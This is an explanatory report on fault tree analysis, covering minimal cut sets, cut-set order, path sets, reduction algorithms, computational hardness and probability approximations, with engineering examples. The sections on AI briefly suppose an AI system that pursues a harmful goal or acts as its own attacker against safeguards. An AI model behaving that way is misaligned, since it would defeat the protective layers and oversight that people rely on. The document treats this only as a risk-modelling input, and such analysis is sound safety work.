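# Minimal cut sets, cut-set order and single points of failure in catastrophe models

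## What fault trees and minimal cut sets are

A fault tree is a diagram of how individual failures can combine to cause one unwanted outcome, such as the rupture of a boiler or the accidental launch of a missile. The analyst works backwards from the outcome, asking what would be enough to cause each event, and stops at failures that need no further explanation or cannot be explained further. A minimal cut set is a combination of these failures that is sufficient to cause the outcome, but would not be if any one of them were removed. Its order is the number of failures it contains. Engineers developed the method for missiles and later applied it to nuclear power and aviation, where it helps them judge how many failures must occur together to cause deaths. The same question arises for catastrophes that artificial intelligence (AI) systems might cause.

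### A hot-water tank

Fault tree analysis began at Bell Telephone Laboratories, which explained it in a September 1962 study using the example of a domestic hot-water tank. Boeing's *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan* reprints part of that study. A gas flame heats the water. A device measures the temperature and signals a controller, which closes the gas valve once the water is hot enough. If the flame still stays on, pressure builds up until a relief valve opens and releases it.

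The top event is the unwanted outcome at the head of the tree, here the rupture of the tank. A tree has only one, and the choice matters. As Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981), in *Fault Tree Handbook*, warn, a top event that is too general makes the analysis unmanageable, and one that is too specific gives too narrow a view of the system. At the bottom of the tree stand the basic events, the failures or conditions that the analyst does not break down further. Bell's tree has four:

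- A: the relief valve fails to open.
- B: the temperature device fails to signal the controller.
- C: the controller fails to operate the gas valve.
- D: the gas valve fails to close.

Gates connect the basic events to the top event. The output of an AND gate occurs when all its inputs occur, and the output of an OR gate occurs when at least one does. Boeing's *Fault Tree for Safety* gives a rule for choosing between them. An event that would cause the next higher event by itself goes under an OR gate. Otherwise, the analyst works out what is necessary and sufficient for the higher event and uses an AND gate. In the tank example, B, C and D each keep the flame burning, so they go under an OR gate. A burning flame bursts the tank only if the relief valve also fails (event A), so the output of that OR gate and event A go under an AND gate.

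OR and AND gates also differ in how their inputs relate to the output. Vesely and colleagues point out that each input to an OR gate is the output restated with a more specific cause. For example, "the flame stays on because the gas valve has jammed" is one way for the flame to stay on. The inputs to an AND gate instead act together to cause a new event.

With a plus sign for OR and a dot for AND, the whole tree fits on one line, where F is the rupture:

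F = A · (B + C + D) = A·B + A·C + A·D

### Cut sets and their order

A cut set is any set of basic events that together cause the top event. Four basic events can occur or fail to occur in sixteen combinations, and the tank bursts in the seven where A occurs with at least one of the other three. All seven are cut sets, but four of them include events that aren't needed. If the relief valve has stuck and the gas valve has jammed, for example, the tank bursts whether or not the controller is also broken. Removing the unneeded events leaves three minimal cut sets, {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, D}, which are the three products in the formula. They are easy to see in a tree this small, but a large tree has to be reduced systematically with Boolean algebra, the algebra of true and false statements.

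Andrews and Lunt note in *An Introduction to Fault Tree Analysis* that two engineers will probably draw different trees for the same system failure, but that the trees yield the same minimal cut sets if they represent the same logic. When two analysts disagree, it is therefore better to compare their cut sets than their diagrams, because the shape of a diagram is partly a matter of taste.

All three minimal cut sets of the tank have order two. Vesely and colleagues give an example of order three, in which a site loses all its own direct-current power only if two diesel generators and a battery all fail. A cut set is minimal if every event in it is needed for the set to cause the failure. It need not have the fewest events of any set in the tree, so one tree can have minimal cut sets of several orders.

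Bell's analysts stated explicitly that the failures in a cut set have to coexist, which is a weaker condition than happening at the same moment. If a relief valve seizes up months before the controller breaks, the pair is as dangerous as if both had failed at once.

A basic event that forms a minimal cut set on its own, and so has order one, is a single point of failure. Bell's tree contains none. But its authors took the tank itself to be sound, and a tank can also burst below the pressure for which its makers designed it, because of a defective weld, which is an example that Vesely and colleagues use for another purpose. Call the defective weld E and suppose that it gives way in ordinary use. The formula becomes

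F = E + A·B + A·C + A·D

and the household now has a single point of failure that was missing from the first tree, though nothing in the basement has changed. Vesely and colleagues stress that a fault tree covers only the faults that the analyst judges most credible. "No single point of failure" is accordingly a statement about a tree, and it holds for the system only so far as the tree is complete.

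### Path sets

Cut sets list what suffices for the accident. Path sets list what suffices to prevent it: a path set is a set of basic events whose non-occurrence guarantees that the top event does not occur. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, a handbook for the US space agency NASA, suggest "minimal prevention sets" as a more descriptive name for the minimal ones. To find them, the analyst negates the formula, which turns every AND into an OR and every OR into an AND. For Bell's original tank, without the weld:

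not F = (not A) + (not B) · (not C) · (not D)

The minimal path sets are {A} and {B, C, D}. The top event cannot occur if the relief valve works, or if the temperature device, the controller and the gas valve all work.

Cut sets and path sets are easy to confuse because both are made up of the same basic events. For example, {B, C, D} is a path set because the tank stays intact if none of the three events happens. It is not a cut set, since even if all three happen, the tank stays intact as long as the relief valve opens.

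A path set must contain at least one event from every cut set, or some cut set could still occur in full and burst the tank. Once the weld is in the tree, E must appear in every path set, and the minimal path sets become {A, E} and {B, C, D, E}. Single points of failure matter in practice because work on other parts of the system can make the accident less likely but cannot rule it out.

### When an added failure would help

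This report uses the term "cut set" only for trees in which an additional failure never makes the system safer. Trees that contain only AND and OR gates always have this property. In any tree with this property, adding events to a cut set always gives another cut set, so the minimal cut sets fully determine the tree's logic.

Real systems do not always have this property. In the hot-water tank example, Bell's analysts observed that a hot tap or check valve stuck open would let water out of the tank and so prevent the rupture. They assumed that both worked properly and left these failures out. Andrews and Lunt make the same choice a general guideline under the name "no miracles". If a component's normal working lets a fault spread, the analyst assumes that the component works normally and does not rely on a failure that happens to stop the sequence.

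To include the tap, an analyst would need a third kind of gate, NOT, whose output occurs when its input does not. The pair {A, B} would then cause a rupture only if the tap were not stuck open. Ignoring lucky failures avoids this complication, and the resulting error is cautious because it can only make the calculated risk too high.

### Initiating events and safety layers

The formula treats A, B, C and D alike, but they play different roles in the accident. A jammed gas valve makes the water overheat and the pressure rise. This is the initiating event, the disturbance that starts an accident and requires the protective measures to act. The relief valve is a safety layer, a measure meant to stop an accident even if other measures fail. Some authors call it a barrier. A seized relief valve doesn't start an accident, and may go unnoticed for years until the flame fails to go out.

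Bell's engineers saw that the order of the failures affects the odds of a rupture. If the heating fails first and the relief valve works, hot water floods the basement, and somebody will presumably notice, shut the system down and have it repaired. A rupture is more likely if the relief valve has already failed when the heating fails.

The distinction also affects the order of the cut sets. Andrews and Lunt draw a tree for a fire-protection system whose top event is that the system fails to respond to a fire. Either a pump that does not start or blocked nozzles can cause this alone, but the fire goes undetected only if the smoke detector and the heat detector both fail. This gives two minimal cut sets of order one and one of order two. The fire is not a basic event, because the top event is conditional on it. If the top event were "the building burns down", the fire would join every set,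 so each order would rise by one and there would be no single points of failure, even though the pump would be no more reliable. A claim about single points of failure therefore means little unless the reader knows whether its author counted the initiating event.

Defense in depth means designing a system with multiple independent and redundant layers, so that operators never rely on just one, however robust it is (US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Defense in depth*). Drouin, Wagner and colleagues acknowledge in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (2016) that people have not always used the term consistently. Each further layer that must fail adds at least one event to the cut set, provided that the layers are independent.

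Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates the probabilities of accidents from fault trees, event trees and failure data. An event tree starts from an initiating event and branches according to whether each safety layer works. Fault trees give the probability that a given layer fails. Stamatelatos and colleagues write that a PRA for something as complex as the Space Shuttle can involve tens of thousands of accident sequences and hundreds of fault trees.

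### From Minuteman to the nuclear regulator

The US Air Force wanted to know how likely its Minuteman nuclear missiles were to launch by accident, and a Bell Telephone Laboratories study of 15 September 1962 examined the launch control system for failures that would make this more likely. Andrews and Lunt credit the idea of fault trees to an engineer named Watson. Ericson (1999), in slides on the method's history, also credits a colleague, A. Mearns, and dates the work to about 1961. Boeing then extended the analysis to a later version of the whole weapon system, and seven contractors, including Boeing, each prepared detailed trees for their own equipment. According to Vesely and colleagues, three top events were enough for an overview of the entire Minuteman system: an inadvertent programmed launch, an accidental ignition of the motor and a faulty launch.

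Stamatelatos and colleagues recount that an early calculation for the Apollo programme gave an unacceptably low probability of bringing astronauts back from the moon, and that the result discouraged NASA from using quantitative risk analysis until after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. Nuclear power adopted fault trees sooner. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 applied fault trees and event trees to commercial reactors. Although the study's record is mixed, a group that reviewed it recommended that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission use both more widely. That recommendation led to the *Fault Tree Handbook*, which the Commission published in January 1981. The handbook grew out of a course taught to more than 200 of the Commission's staff and contractors.

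### Two questions for AI

Applying fault trees to AI requires deciding what counts as a basic event. Boeing told its Minuteman contractors to develop each tree down to the level at which they could readily substantiate a probability of failure. Engineers can do this for relays and valves because they have tables of failure rates for such parts. Even so, the level at which a tree stops depends on who is doing the analysis. Vesely and colleagues give the example of a doorbell switch that fails to make contact. The engineer responsible for the whole bell treats this failure as a cause, while the switch's designer treats it as an effect of problems such as corrosion or broken contacts. An AI system has no comparable list of parts with known failure rates. An analyst might enter "the model pursues a harmful goal" as one basic event or divide it into several that must coincide, and this choice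 would change the order of every cut set that contains it.

The basic events in a fault tree may not happen at random. Boeing's ground rules for Minuteman stated that they would, and its definition of a fault excluded human intervention. The later aircraft booklet included human error, even the deliberate operation of a wrong switch, but treated it as another probability to be measured in a flight simulator. This approach doesn't account for someone searching for a combination of events that would cause the failure. Vesely and colleagues mention the difficulty only briefly, suggesting that an analysis of the loss of a submarine might separate failure under hostile attack from failure in routine operation. That separation is harder for AI because the attacker may be a user or the system itself.

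## How a fault tree is reduced to its minimal cut sets

The minimal cut sets of the hot-water tank were easy to find because each basic event appears only once in its tree. In larger trees the same event often appears in several places, since one valve or power supply can affect several parts of a system. Multiplying out the formula then produces combinations with repeated or unneeded events, which the analyst removes with Boolean algebra.

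### The pumping system

Vesely and colleagues give the example of a reactor that receives water through one valve and two pumps, either of which is enough to keep the water flowing. The top event, T, is that no water reaches the reactor. Leaving out the pipes, there are three basic events:

- A: pump 1 fails to run.
- B: pump 2 fails to run.
- C: the valve fails closed.

It is clear from the layout that the water stops if the valve closes or both pumps fail. An analyst could still draw a more complicated tree with the same logic. The handbook reduces one in which every basic event appears twice:

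- T = G1 · G2
- G1 = A + G3
- G2 = C + G4
- G3 = B + C
- G4 = A · B

G1 occurs if anything at all has failed, and G2 occurs if the valve has closed or both pumps have failed. Substituting G3 into G1 and G4 into G2 gives

T = (A + B + C) · (C + A·B)

Three Boolean laws reduce this to the minimal cut sets.

1. The distributive law, X·(Y + Z) = X·Y + X·Z, works as in ordinary algebra. Multiplying out the brackets gives six products: T = A·C + A·A·B + B·C + B·A·B + C·C + C·A·B.
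2. The idempotent law has two forms, X·X = X and X + X = X. "The valve has closed and the valve has closed" means only that the valve has closed, so C·C becomes C. Likewise, A·A·B and B·A·B both become A·B, and one copy of A·B is enough. This leaves T = A·C + A·B + B·C + C + A·B·C.
3. The law of absorption is X + X·Y = X. If C is sufficient by itself, then A·C, B·C and A·B·C add nothing. This leaves T = C + A·B.

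The minimal cut sets are {C} and {A, B}. The valve is a single point of failure, and the pumps form a cut set of order two.

This calculation worked from the bottom of the tree up. An analyst can also start from T and replace each gate with its inputs until only basic events remain. Vesely and colleagues note that the bottom-up method can take longer but also yields the minimal cut sets of every gate.

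### Why repeated events spoil a gate-by-gate calculation

An analyst could instead skip the algebra and calculate a probability for each gate in turn. Suppose A, B and C are independent and each has a probability of 0.1. For an AND gate with independent inputs, the analyst multiplies the input probabilities. For an OR gate, the analyst multiplies the probabilities that the inputs do not occur and subtracts the result from 1. This gives 0.271 for G1 and 0.109 for G2. Multiplying these, which treats G1 and G2 as independent, gives about 0.030 for T.

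The correct answer is 0.109, more than three times as high. The reduced formula gives 0.1 for the valve plus 0.01 for the two pumps, minus 0.001 for the overlap. The error comes from the last multiplication, which treats G1 and G2 as independent. G2 cannot occur without G1, so also requiring G1 does not lower the probability of the top event.

*Fault Tree Analysis*, by Ruijters and Stoelinga, gives the extreme case of an AND gate whose two inputs are the same event. If that event has a probability of 0.1, so does the gate's output, but treating the inputs as independent gives 0.01. For an OR gate, the same assumption gives 0.19, which is too high. The error under AND gates is more dangerous because it makes a shared component look like two independent safeguards.

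*Fault tree reliability analysis via squarefree polynomials* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2023) gives a more realistic example, a small aircraft with two engines and one fuel tank. Each engine's rotor is assumed to fail with probability 0.4, and the fuel to run out with probability 0.3. The aircraft fails if both engines do. Calculated gate by gate, each engine fails with probability 0.58 and both fail with probability 0.336, but the true probability that both fail is 0.412. The tree has the same logic as the pumping system, with the fuel as a single point of failure and the two rotors as a pair.

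Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's remedy is to keep each shared event as a symbol, apply the idempotent law whenever that symbol is multiplied by itself, and substitute the event's probability only when the event will not appear again in the calculation. The method is fast when few events or gates are shared. On randomly generated trees with about four shared nodes on average, it was faster than an established program, Storm-dft, in 95% of cases. With about ten shared nodes, Storm-dft was faster in 76% of cases.

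### The MOCUS algorithm

MOCUS, a computer code from 1972, reduces a fault tree from the top down using a table. *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (Jahanian, 2025) explains its rules. The table starts with the top event in a single cell, and each step replaces a gate with its inputs. The inputs of an AND gate go into the same row, while those of an OR gate go into separate rows. When only basic events remain, every row is a cut set, and the algorithm deletes those that are not minimal.

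For the pumping system the table develops as follows, with semicolons between rows:

| Gate replaced | Rows after the step |
|---|---|
| T (AND) | G1, G2 |
| G1 (OR) | A, G2; G3, G2 |
| G3 (OR) | A, G2; B, G2; C, G2 |
| G2 (OR) | A, C; A, G4; B, C; B, G4; C, C; C, G4 |
| G4 (AND) | A, C; A, A, B; B, C; B, A, B; C, C; C, A, B |

The last line contains the same six products as the algebra. The algorithm removes repeated events within each row, which gives {A, C}, {A, B}, {B, C}, {A, B}, {C} and {A, B, C}. It then deletes the duplicate of {A, B} and every row that contains C along with other events, leaving {C} and {A, B}.

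The weakness of this method is that the table can grow very large before the deletions shrink it. Even in this tiny tree, four of the six final rows are unnecessary.

### Binary decision diagrams

A binary decision diagram represents a fault tree without writing out the products. Each node is a yes-or-no question about whether a basic event has occurred, with a branch for each answer. The questions follow the same order on every path. A path ends at 1 if the top event occurs and at 0 if it does not. Paths that lead to the same remaining questions share nodes, which keeps the diagram small.

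If the pumping system's diagram starts with C, the path goes to 1 if C has occurred and to A if it has not. From A, the path goes to 0 if A has not occurred and to B if it has. The path from B ends at 1 if B has occurred and at 0 otherwise. Two paths reach 1, and the events that have occurred along them give the minimal cut sets, {C} and {A, B}.

The order of the questions can change what these paths contain. With the order A, B, C, three paths reach 1, and their yes answers are {A, B}, {A, C} and {C}. The second cut set is not minimal, because the valve, C, is enough alone. *BDDs Strike Back* (Basgöze, Volk and colleagues, 2022) describes an algorithm by the computer scientist Antoine Rauzy that removes such sets. At each node, it compares the two branches and drops from the yes branch any set that the no branch already covers. At the node for A, the yes branch contains {B} and {C}, and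 the no branch contains {C}. The algorithm therefore keeps only {B} in the yes branch, which gives the minimal cut sets {A, B} and {C}. It works only for trees in which an additional failure never makes the system safer.

The order also affects the diagram's size. The two diagrams just described have three question nodes each, but the order A, C, B needs four. The difference can be much greater in large trees. Ruijters and Stoelinga report that a diagram's size grows exponentially with the size of the tree in the worst case and linearly in the best, and that in practice using diagrams is usually faster than manipulating the formula.

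Diagrams also give the exact probability of the top event without a list of cut sets. At each node, the program multiplies the result of the yes branch by the event's probability and the result of the no branch by the probability that the event does not occur, then adds the two. For the pumping system, with C as the first node, this gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.109. The calculation does not double-count C because each path includes C at most once.

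### How the number of cut sets explodes

Suppose an accident requires ten safety layers to fail, and each layer can fail in five ways. The fault tree is small, with fifty basic events under ten OR gates and one AND gate at the top. Each minimal cut set contains one failure from each layer, so there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, minimal cut sets. Adding an eleventh layer with five ways to fail would multiply that number by five.

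Gates that require a certain number of failures from a group cause the same problem. If a system fails when any ten of its twenty sensors fail, that gate has 184,756 minimal cut sets. Vesely and colleagues mention a tree with 299 basic events and 324 gates that had more than 64 million cut sets. They warn that the number of events and gates is a very poor guide to the number of cut sets.

Analysts usually truncate the list of cut sets, discarding some during the reduction so that the computer never has to store them. The most common rule is to discard every set above a chosen order, because many independent failures are unlikely to coincide. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 kept only sets of order one and two when it calculated the effect of independent failures. Another rule is to discard sets whose probability falls below a threshold, but this requires failure probabilities for the basic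 events from the start.

Vesely and colleagues identify two drawbacks of truncation. The first is that the analyst cannot determine the total probability of the discarded sets, which can be substantial if there are very many of them. In the example with ten layers, suppose every basic event is independent and has a probability of 0.1. Each cut set then has a probability of one in ten billion, so a threshold of one in a billion would discard them all and leave a calculated risk of zero. The true probability of the accident is about 1.3 in 10,000. A decision diagram would give that figure directly, provided it did not become too large.

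Discarding high-order sets can also hide dependent failures. A set of order six may look negligible if its events are assumed to be independent, but one shared cause could bring about all six. The analyst therefore needs to examine the discarded sets separately. The Reactor Safety Study examined its higher-order sets for shared causes.

### Which problems are hard

A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give fast methods for a large class of problems for which nobody has found one. A method is "fast" here if the time it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. "Finding minimal cut sets" can refer to several problems, some of which are easy, though authors often describe it as NP-hard.

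Finding one minimal cut set is easy in a tree of AND and OR gates. The analyst starts with all the basic events and removes them one at a time, putting an event back if the top event would no longer occur without it. In the pumping system, removing A and then B leaves {C}, while removing C first leaves {A, B}.

Finding every single point of failure is also easy, since the analyst only has to test each basic event alone, which takes 299 tests for the tree with 299 basic events. Testing all pairs takes 44,551 tests and all triples about 4.4 million, which a computer can manage. PREP, the first computer code for finding cut sets, was released in 1970 and had an option that worked this way, but Vesely and colleagues say that it took prohibitively long for large sets in large trees. Janardhanan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fast-MCS*, found the same for the related problem of which nodes in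 a network must fail to disconnect two others. On small networks, their program was about 100 times as fast as trying combinations, and on larger ones it was over 1,000 times as fast.

Listing all the minimal cut sets can take exponential time because the list can be exponentially long and an algorithm needs time to write out each set. Ruijters and Stoelinga use this point to question a published claim of an algorithm whose running time grows only linearly with the number of basic events.

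Finding a cut set of the lowest order is NP-hard when gates can share events, because vertex cover, a standard NP-hard problem, can be written as a fault tree. An example of vertex cover is a building in which every corridor needs a guard at at least one of its ends, and the owner wants to hire as few guards as possible. In the fault tree, each junction is a basic event, each corridor is an OR gate with its two ends as inputs, and the top event is an AND gate over all the corridors. A cut set is then a placement of guards that covers every corridor, and a cut set of the lowest order uses the fewest guards.

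Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg argues that calculating the exact probability of the top event is also NP-hard. His proof shows that a fast method for this would find a minimal cut set, and he cites an earlier paper by Rauzy for the claim that finding one is hard. But the trees in question have only AND and OR gates, and removing events one at a time finds a minimal cut set in them quickly, so the claim cannot be right unless every NP problem is easy. The conclusion still holds for a different reason. If every basic event has the same, extremely small probability, the lowest order of any cut set can be worked out from the probability of the top event, and finding that order is hard. The difficulty comes from events or gates with more than one parent. When there are none, the gate-by-gate calculation is correct and takes linear time.

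Decision diagrams do not remove this difficulty. Ruijters and Stoelinga note that even deciding whether a given order of questions produces the smallest diagram is NP-complete, and therefore NP-hard. These results concern the worst case, and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg acknowledges that decision diagrams seldom reach their worst-case size in practice.

### Finding the most probable cut set without a list

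An analyst who only wants the most probable minimal cut set doesn't need to list them all. Barrère and Hankin (2020), in *MaxSAT Evaluation 2020*, use a MaxSAT solver to find it. This is a program that looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of required conditions at the lowest total penalty. They call the problem NP-complete but don't prove it there. The guard example implies that the problem is at least NP-hard, because if all events are equally probable, the most probable cut set is one of the lowest order.

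The compulsory condition is that the top event occurs. To express it, Barrère and Hankin swap all the AND and OR gates, which gives a formula for the system staying safe. Each variable in this formula means that a basic event does not occur. The solver must make the formula false, and the variables it sets to false correspond to the events in the cut set. The Tseitin transformation rewrites the condition in the form that solvers accept without increasing its size exponentially.

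The probability of a cut set is the product of its events' probabilities, but a MaxSAT solver adds penalties. Barrère and Hankin therefore set each event's penalty to the negative logarithm of its probability, so that the lowest sum corresponds to the highest product. If the valve in the pumping system fails with probability 0.001 and each pump with probability 0.05, the penalty is 6.91 for the valve and 3.00 for each pump. The solver chooses the two pumps, at a total of 5.99, although the valve's failure alone would stop the water. It won't add an unneeded event, because that would increase the total. Someone planning an attack could run the same search with the cost of causing each event as its penalty.

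Barrère and Hankin's example is a fire-protection system that fails if there is no water, if the nozzles are blocked, if both sensors fail, or if both ways of triggering the sprinklers fail. The most probable minimal cut set is the failure of both sensors, which has a probability of 0.02, higher than that of either single point of failure (no water or blocked nozzles).

Barrère and Hankin also tested the method on 80 artificial trees with 2,500 to 10,000 nodes, and each took about 0.2 to 2.3 seconds on a laptop. These times are impressive, but the trees don't resemble those of engineered systems. They were generated at random, and each basic event was given a random probability between 0 and 1. In 44 of the 80 trees, the answer was a single event with a probability above 0.75, a flaw that engineers could probably find without a solver. In the other 36, it was a set of 13 to 1,041 events.

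## Why small cut sets usually dominate the risk, and when they do not

Engineers usually expect a smaller cut set to be more probable than a larger one. Vesely and colleagues explain that if components fail with a probability of about one in a thousand, a cut set of order one has a probability of about 10⁻³, order two about 10⁻⁶ and order three about 10⁻⁹. They call this ranking only a "gross indication" of importance, because components differ in how likely they are to fail. In Barrère and Hankin's fire-protection system, for example, the most probable cut set was a pair of sensor failures, although the system also had two single points of failure. To check the ranking, engineers need the probability of each cut set and a correct way to combine these probabilities.

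### The probability of one cut set

If the basic events are independent, the probability of a cut set of order k is the product of their probabilities:

P(cut set) = q₁ · q₂ · … · qₖ

A shared cause can make the true probability far higher than this product.

The values of q come from failure data. Vesely and colleagues give a different formula for each way in which a component can fail and come back into service:

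- If nobody can repair the component and it fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, it has failed by time t with probability 1 − e^(−λt). This is close to λt while the result is below 0.1.
- If an alarm reports the failure at once, q is about λ times the average time the component is out of service.
- If the failure stays hidden until a test every T hours, q is about λT/2, because on average the component has been exposed for half the interval. The analyst adds λ times the repair time if that is not negligible.
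- If the component has a fixed chance of failing each time the system calls on it, q is that chance.

The third formula shows how much a cut set's probability can change while its order stays the same. A relief valve that fails once in a million hours has a q of 0.00036 with monthly tests and 0.0044 with yearly tests. Switching a pair of such valves from monthly to yearly tests makes the cut set about 150 times as probable.

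If a cut set contains an initiating event, its value is a frequency. In *SAPHIRE Technical Reference Manual*, which documents a set of risk-analysis programs for nuclear plants, Russell, Atwood and colleagues (1993) calculate this value by multiplying the frequency of the initiating event by the probability that the safety layers fail. For example, if a disturbance happens once in ten years and two safety layers each fail one time in a hundred, an accident happens about once in 100,000 years.

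A system that runs continuously needs a different formula, because the accident begins when the last working component in a cut set fails. For a cut set of two components, the rate of accidents is w₁q₂ + w₂q₁, where w is the rate at which a component fails and q is the probability that it is already out of service. If both components fail once every 10,000 hours and are out of service 1% of the time, both will be out of service together about once every 57 years.

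### Combining the cut sets

The top event occurs if at least one minimal cut set occurs. Adding up the probabilities of the cut sets counts some cases more than once, since two cut sets can occur together. The inclusion-exclusion formula corrects for this exactly. It subtracts the probability of every pair of cut sets occurring together, adds back the probability of every three, and continues with alternating signs:

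P(top) = Σ P(Cᵢ) − Σ P(Cᵢ and Cⱼ) + Σ P(Cᵢ and Cⱼ and Cₖ) − …

For the hot-water tank, the cut sets are {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, D}, where A is the stuck relief valve. {A, B} and {A, C} occur together when A, B and C all occur, so A counts only once in their joint probability. If every basic event is independent and has a probability of 0.1, the formula gives 3 × 0.01 − 3 × 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0271.

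The formula holds even for dependent events, but the analyst needs the joint probabilities to use it. With m cut sets it has 2ᵐ − 1 terms, or more than a billion for thirty cut sets. Russell and colleagues describe it as normally far too cumbersome and use two approximations instead.

The rare-event sum keeps only the first term:

P(top) ≈ Σ P(Cᵢ)

This is never too low, but it can exceed 1. The minimal-cut upper bound treats the cut sets as if they were independent of each other:

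P(top) ≤ 1 − (1 − P(C₁)) · (1 − P(C₂)) · … · (1 − P(Cₘ))

The minimal cut set upper bound never exceeds 1, and it is exact if the basic events are independent and no event belongs to more than one cut set. If cut sets share events, the bound is too high. Lundteigen and Rausand explain in *Chapter 5. Fault Tree Analysis (FTA)* that a shared event makes cut sets tend to occur together, which lowers the chance that at least one occurs.

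For the hot-water tank, the three methods give these results:

| Probability of each basic event | Exact | Minimal-cut upper bound | Rare-event sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000297 | 0.000300 | 0.000300 |
| 0.1 | 0.0271 | 0.0297 | 0.0300 |
| 0.5 | 0.438 | 0.578 | 0.750 |
| 0.9 | 0.899 | 0.993 | 2.430 |

The upper bound also requires a tree without NOT gates. Russell and colleagues warn that it can be much too high in other trees. It can also be too low. For example, if the top event occurs when exactly one of two independent events occurs, and each has a probability of 0.5, the true probability is 0.5 but the "upper bound" is 0.44. Rounding can also make the computed bound too low. When a cut set's probability is around 10⁻¹⁵, the program may round 1 − P(C) to 1 and leave out that cut set's contribution, so Russell and colleagues recommend the rare-event sum for such small values.

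Vesely and colleagues say that the rare-event sum is generally within 10% of the true value if the total is below 0.1. This holds when the basic events are improbable, but a low total alone does not guarantee it. In the earlier example with ten layers that can each fail in five ways, the cut-set probabilities add up to about 0.001, but the true probability is about 0.00013. When all ten layers fail, about two of them have typically failed in more than one way, so on average about seven cut sets occur at once, and the sum counts each of them. The minimal-cut upper bound is also about seven times too high.

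### The pressure tank

Vesely and colleagues work through the calculation for a tank that a pump fills in 60 seconds. When the pressure is high enough, a pressure switch opens and relay K2 cuts the power to the pump. If the switch sticks closed, a timer relay should open relay K1 after 60 seconds of continuous pumping. That removes the current holding K2 closed, so K2 opens and the pump stops. There is no relief valve, and the top event is the tank rupturing after pumping starts.

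There are six basic events:

- T: the tank gives way in normal use (probability 5 × 10⁻⁶).
- K2: relay K2 fails to open (3 × 10⁻⁵).
- S: the pressure switch fails to open (10⁻⁴).
- R: the timer relay fails to open (10⁻⁴).
- K1: relay K1 fails to open (3 × 10⁻⁵).
- S1: the start switch fails to open and keeps supplying current past K1 (3 × 10⁻⁵).

The tree reduces to T + K2 + S·(R + K1 + S1), which gives five minimal cut sets:

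| Minimal cut set | Order | Probability | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| {K2} | 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 86% |
| {T} | 1 | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 14% |
| {S, R} | 2 | 1 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.03% |
| {S, K1} | 2 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.01% |
| {S, S1} | 2 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.01% |

The total is 3.5 × 10⁻⁵. (The handbook gives 3.4 × 10⁻⁵, but its figures add up to 3.5 × 10⁻⁵.) The two single points of failure account for more than 99.9% of the risk. The pressure switch is over three times as likely to fail as K2, but its failure matters much less because something else must fail with it. K2 is a single point of failure because both the normal and emergency shutdowns depend on it.

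Stamatelatos and colleagues report that 10% or less of the contributors often account for 90% or more of the result. This concentration helps engineers decide what to fix, but it also means that omitting one major contributor can cause a large error. When Vesely and colleagues set the pressure tank as a class exercise, the most common mistake was to go straight from the rupture to the pressure switch, which misses K2 and makes the calculated risk seven times too low.

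Stamatelatos and colleagues distrust very low results for a similar reason. They call top-event probabilities of 10⁻⁹ or lower "fictitious" because the analyst has generally missed more likely ways for the event to occur.

Vesely and colleagues suggest replacing K2 with a pair of relays. If either relay could stop the pump and the two failed independently, the total would fall to about 5 × 10⁻⁶, nearly all of it from the tank itself. But they consider the lack of a relief valve a more serious design error, since the system monitors its controls when it should respond to the pressure. Their preferred change is to add a relief valve and remove the timer. With V for a relief valve that fails to open, the formula becomes

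T + V·(K2 + S)

This has the same form as the hot-water tank with a defective weld. Even a relief valve that failed one time in a hundred would reduce the overpumping risk from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶.

### Many large sets can outweigh a small one

Small cut sets dominated the pressure tank's risk because there were few larger ones. By contrast, a system that fails if two particular pumps both fail, or if any three of ten valves fail, has one minimal cut set of order two and 120 of order three. If every component fails independently with probability p, the pair has probability p² and the probabilities of the triples add up to 120p³. The triples therefore contribute more than the pair when p exceeds 1/120, or about 0.0083. This sum counts overlapping triples more than once, but correcting for that raises the threshold only slightly, to about 1/115.

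| Probability of each failure | Both pumps fail | Sum of the 120 triples | At least three valves fail (exact) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.000001 | 0.00000012 | 0.00000012 |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00012 | 0.00011 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

More generally, if all basic events have the same probability p, it takes about 1/p cut sets of one order to match the probability of one cut set of the order below. That is a thousand sets when p is one in a thousand, but only ten when p is one in ten. Large trees can easily contain that many, since the number of combinations tends to grow rapidly with their order.

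The common practice of discarding cut sets above a chosen order can therefore miss much of the risk. In the example with pumps and valves, an analyst who kept only single events and pairs would miss about a tenth of the risk at p = 0.001, more than half at p = 0.01 and almost nine tenths at p = 0.1. Stamatelatos and colleagues list a similar shortcut among the ground rules that past analysts have used. If a tree already has cut sets of order one, two or three, the analyst stops developing any AND gate with four or more inputs, provided the inputs share no hardware. They advise checking whether the rule suits each problem. It suits a system with reliable parts and a few such gates far better than one with unreliable parts and hundreds of gates.

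### Order says little when probabilities are large

Even a single larger cut set can be more likely than a smaller one. Two independent events with a probability of 0.5 each occur together with probability 0.25, and three with probability 0.125, so both sets are more likely than a single event with a probability of 0.1. Six independent events with a probability of 0.9 each occur together with probability 0.53.

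AI risk models often use probabilities of this size. In these models, the order of a cut set is still the number of things that must go wrong, but the analyst has to multiply their probabilities to learn how likely that is. The approximations also become unreliable, as the last two rows of the hot-water tank's results show, so an exact method such as a binary decision diagram is better.

Uncertainty about the probabilities weakens the rule further. Russell and colleagues give the example of two nearly identical pumps whose failures may have no effect on each other. If the analyst takes both failure probabilities from the same data, an estimate that is too low for one pump is too low for both. Their programs therefore let the analyst put the two failures in one "correlation class". The programs repeatedly draw a possible value of the probability at random, use it for every event in the class,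 and recalculate the probability of the top event.

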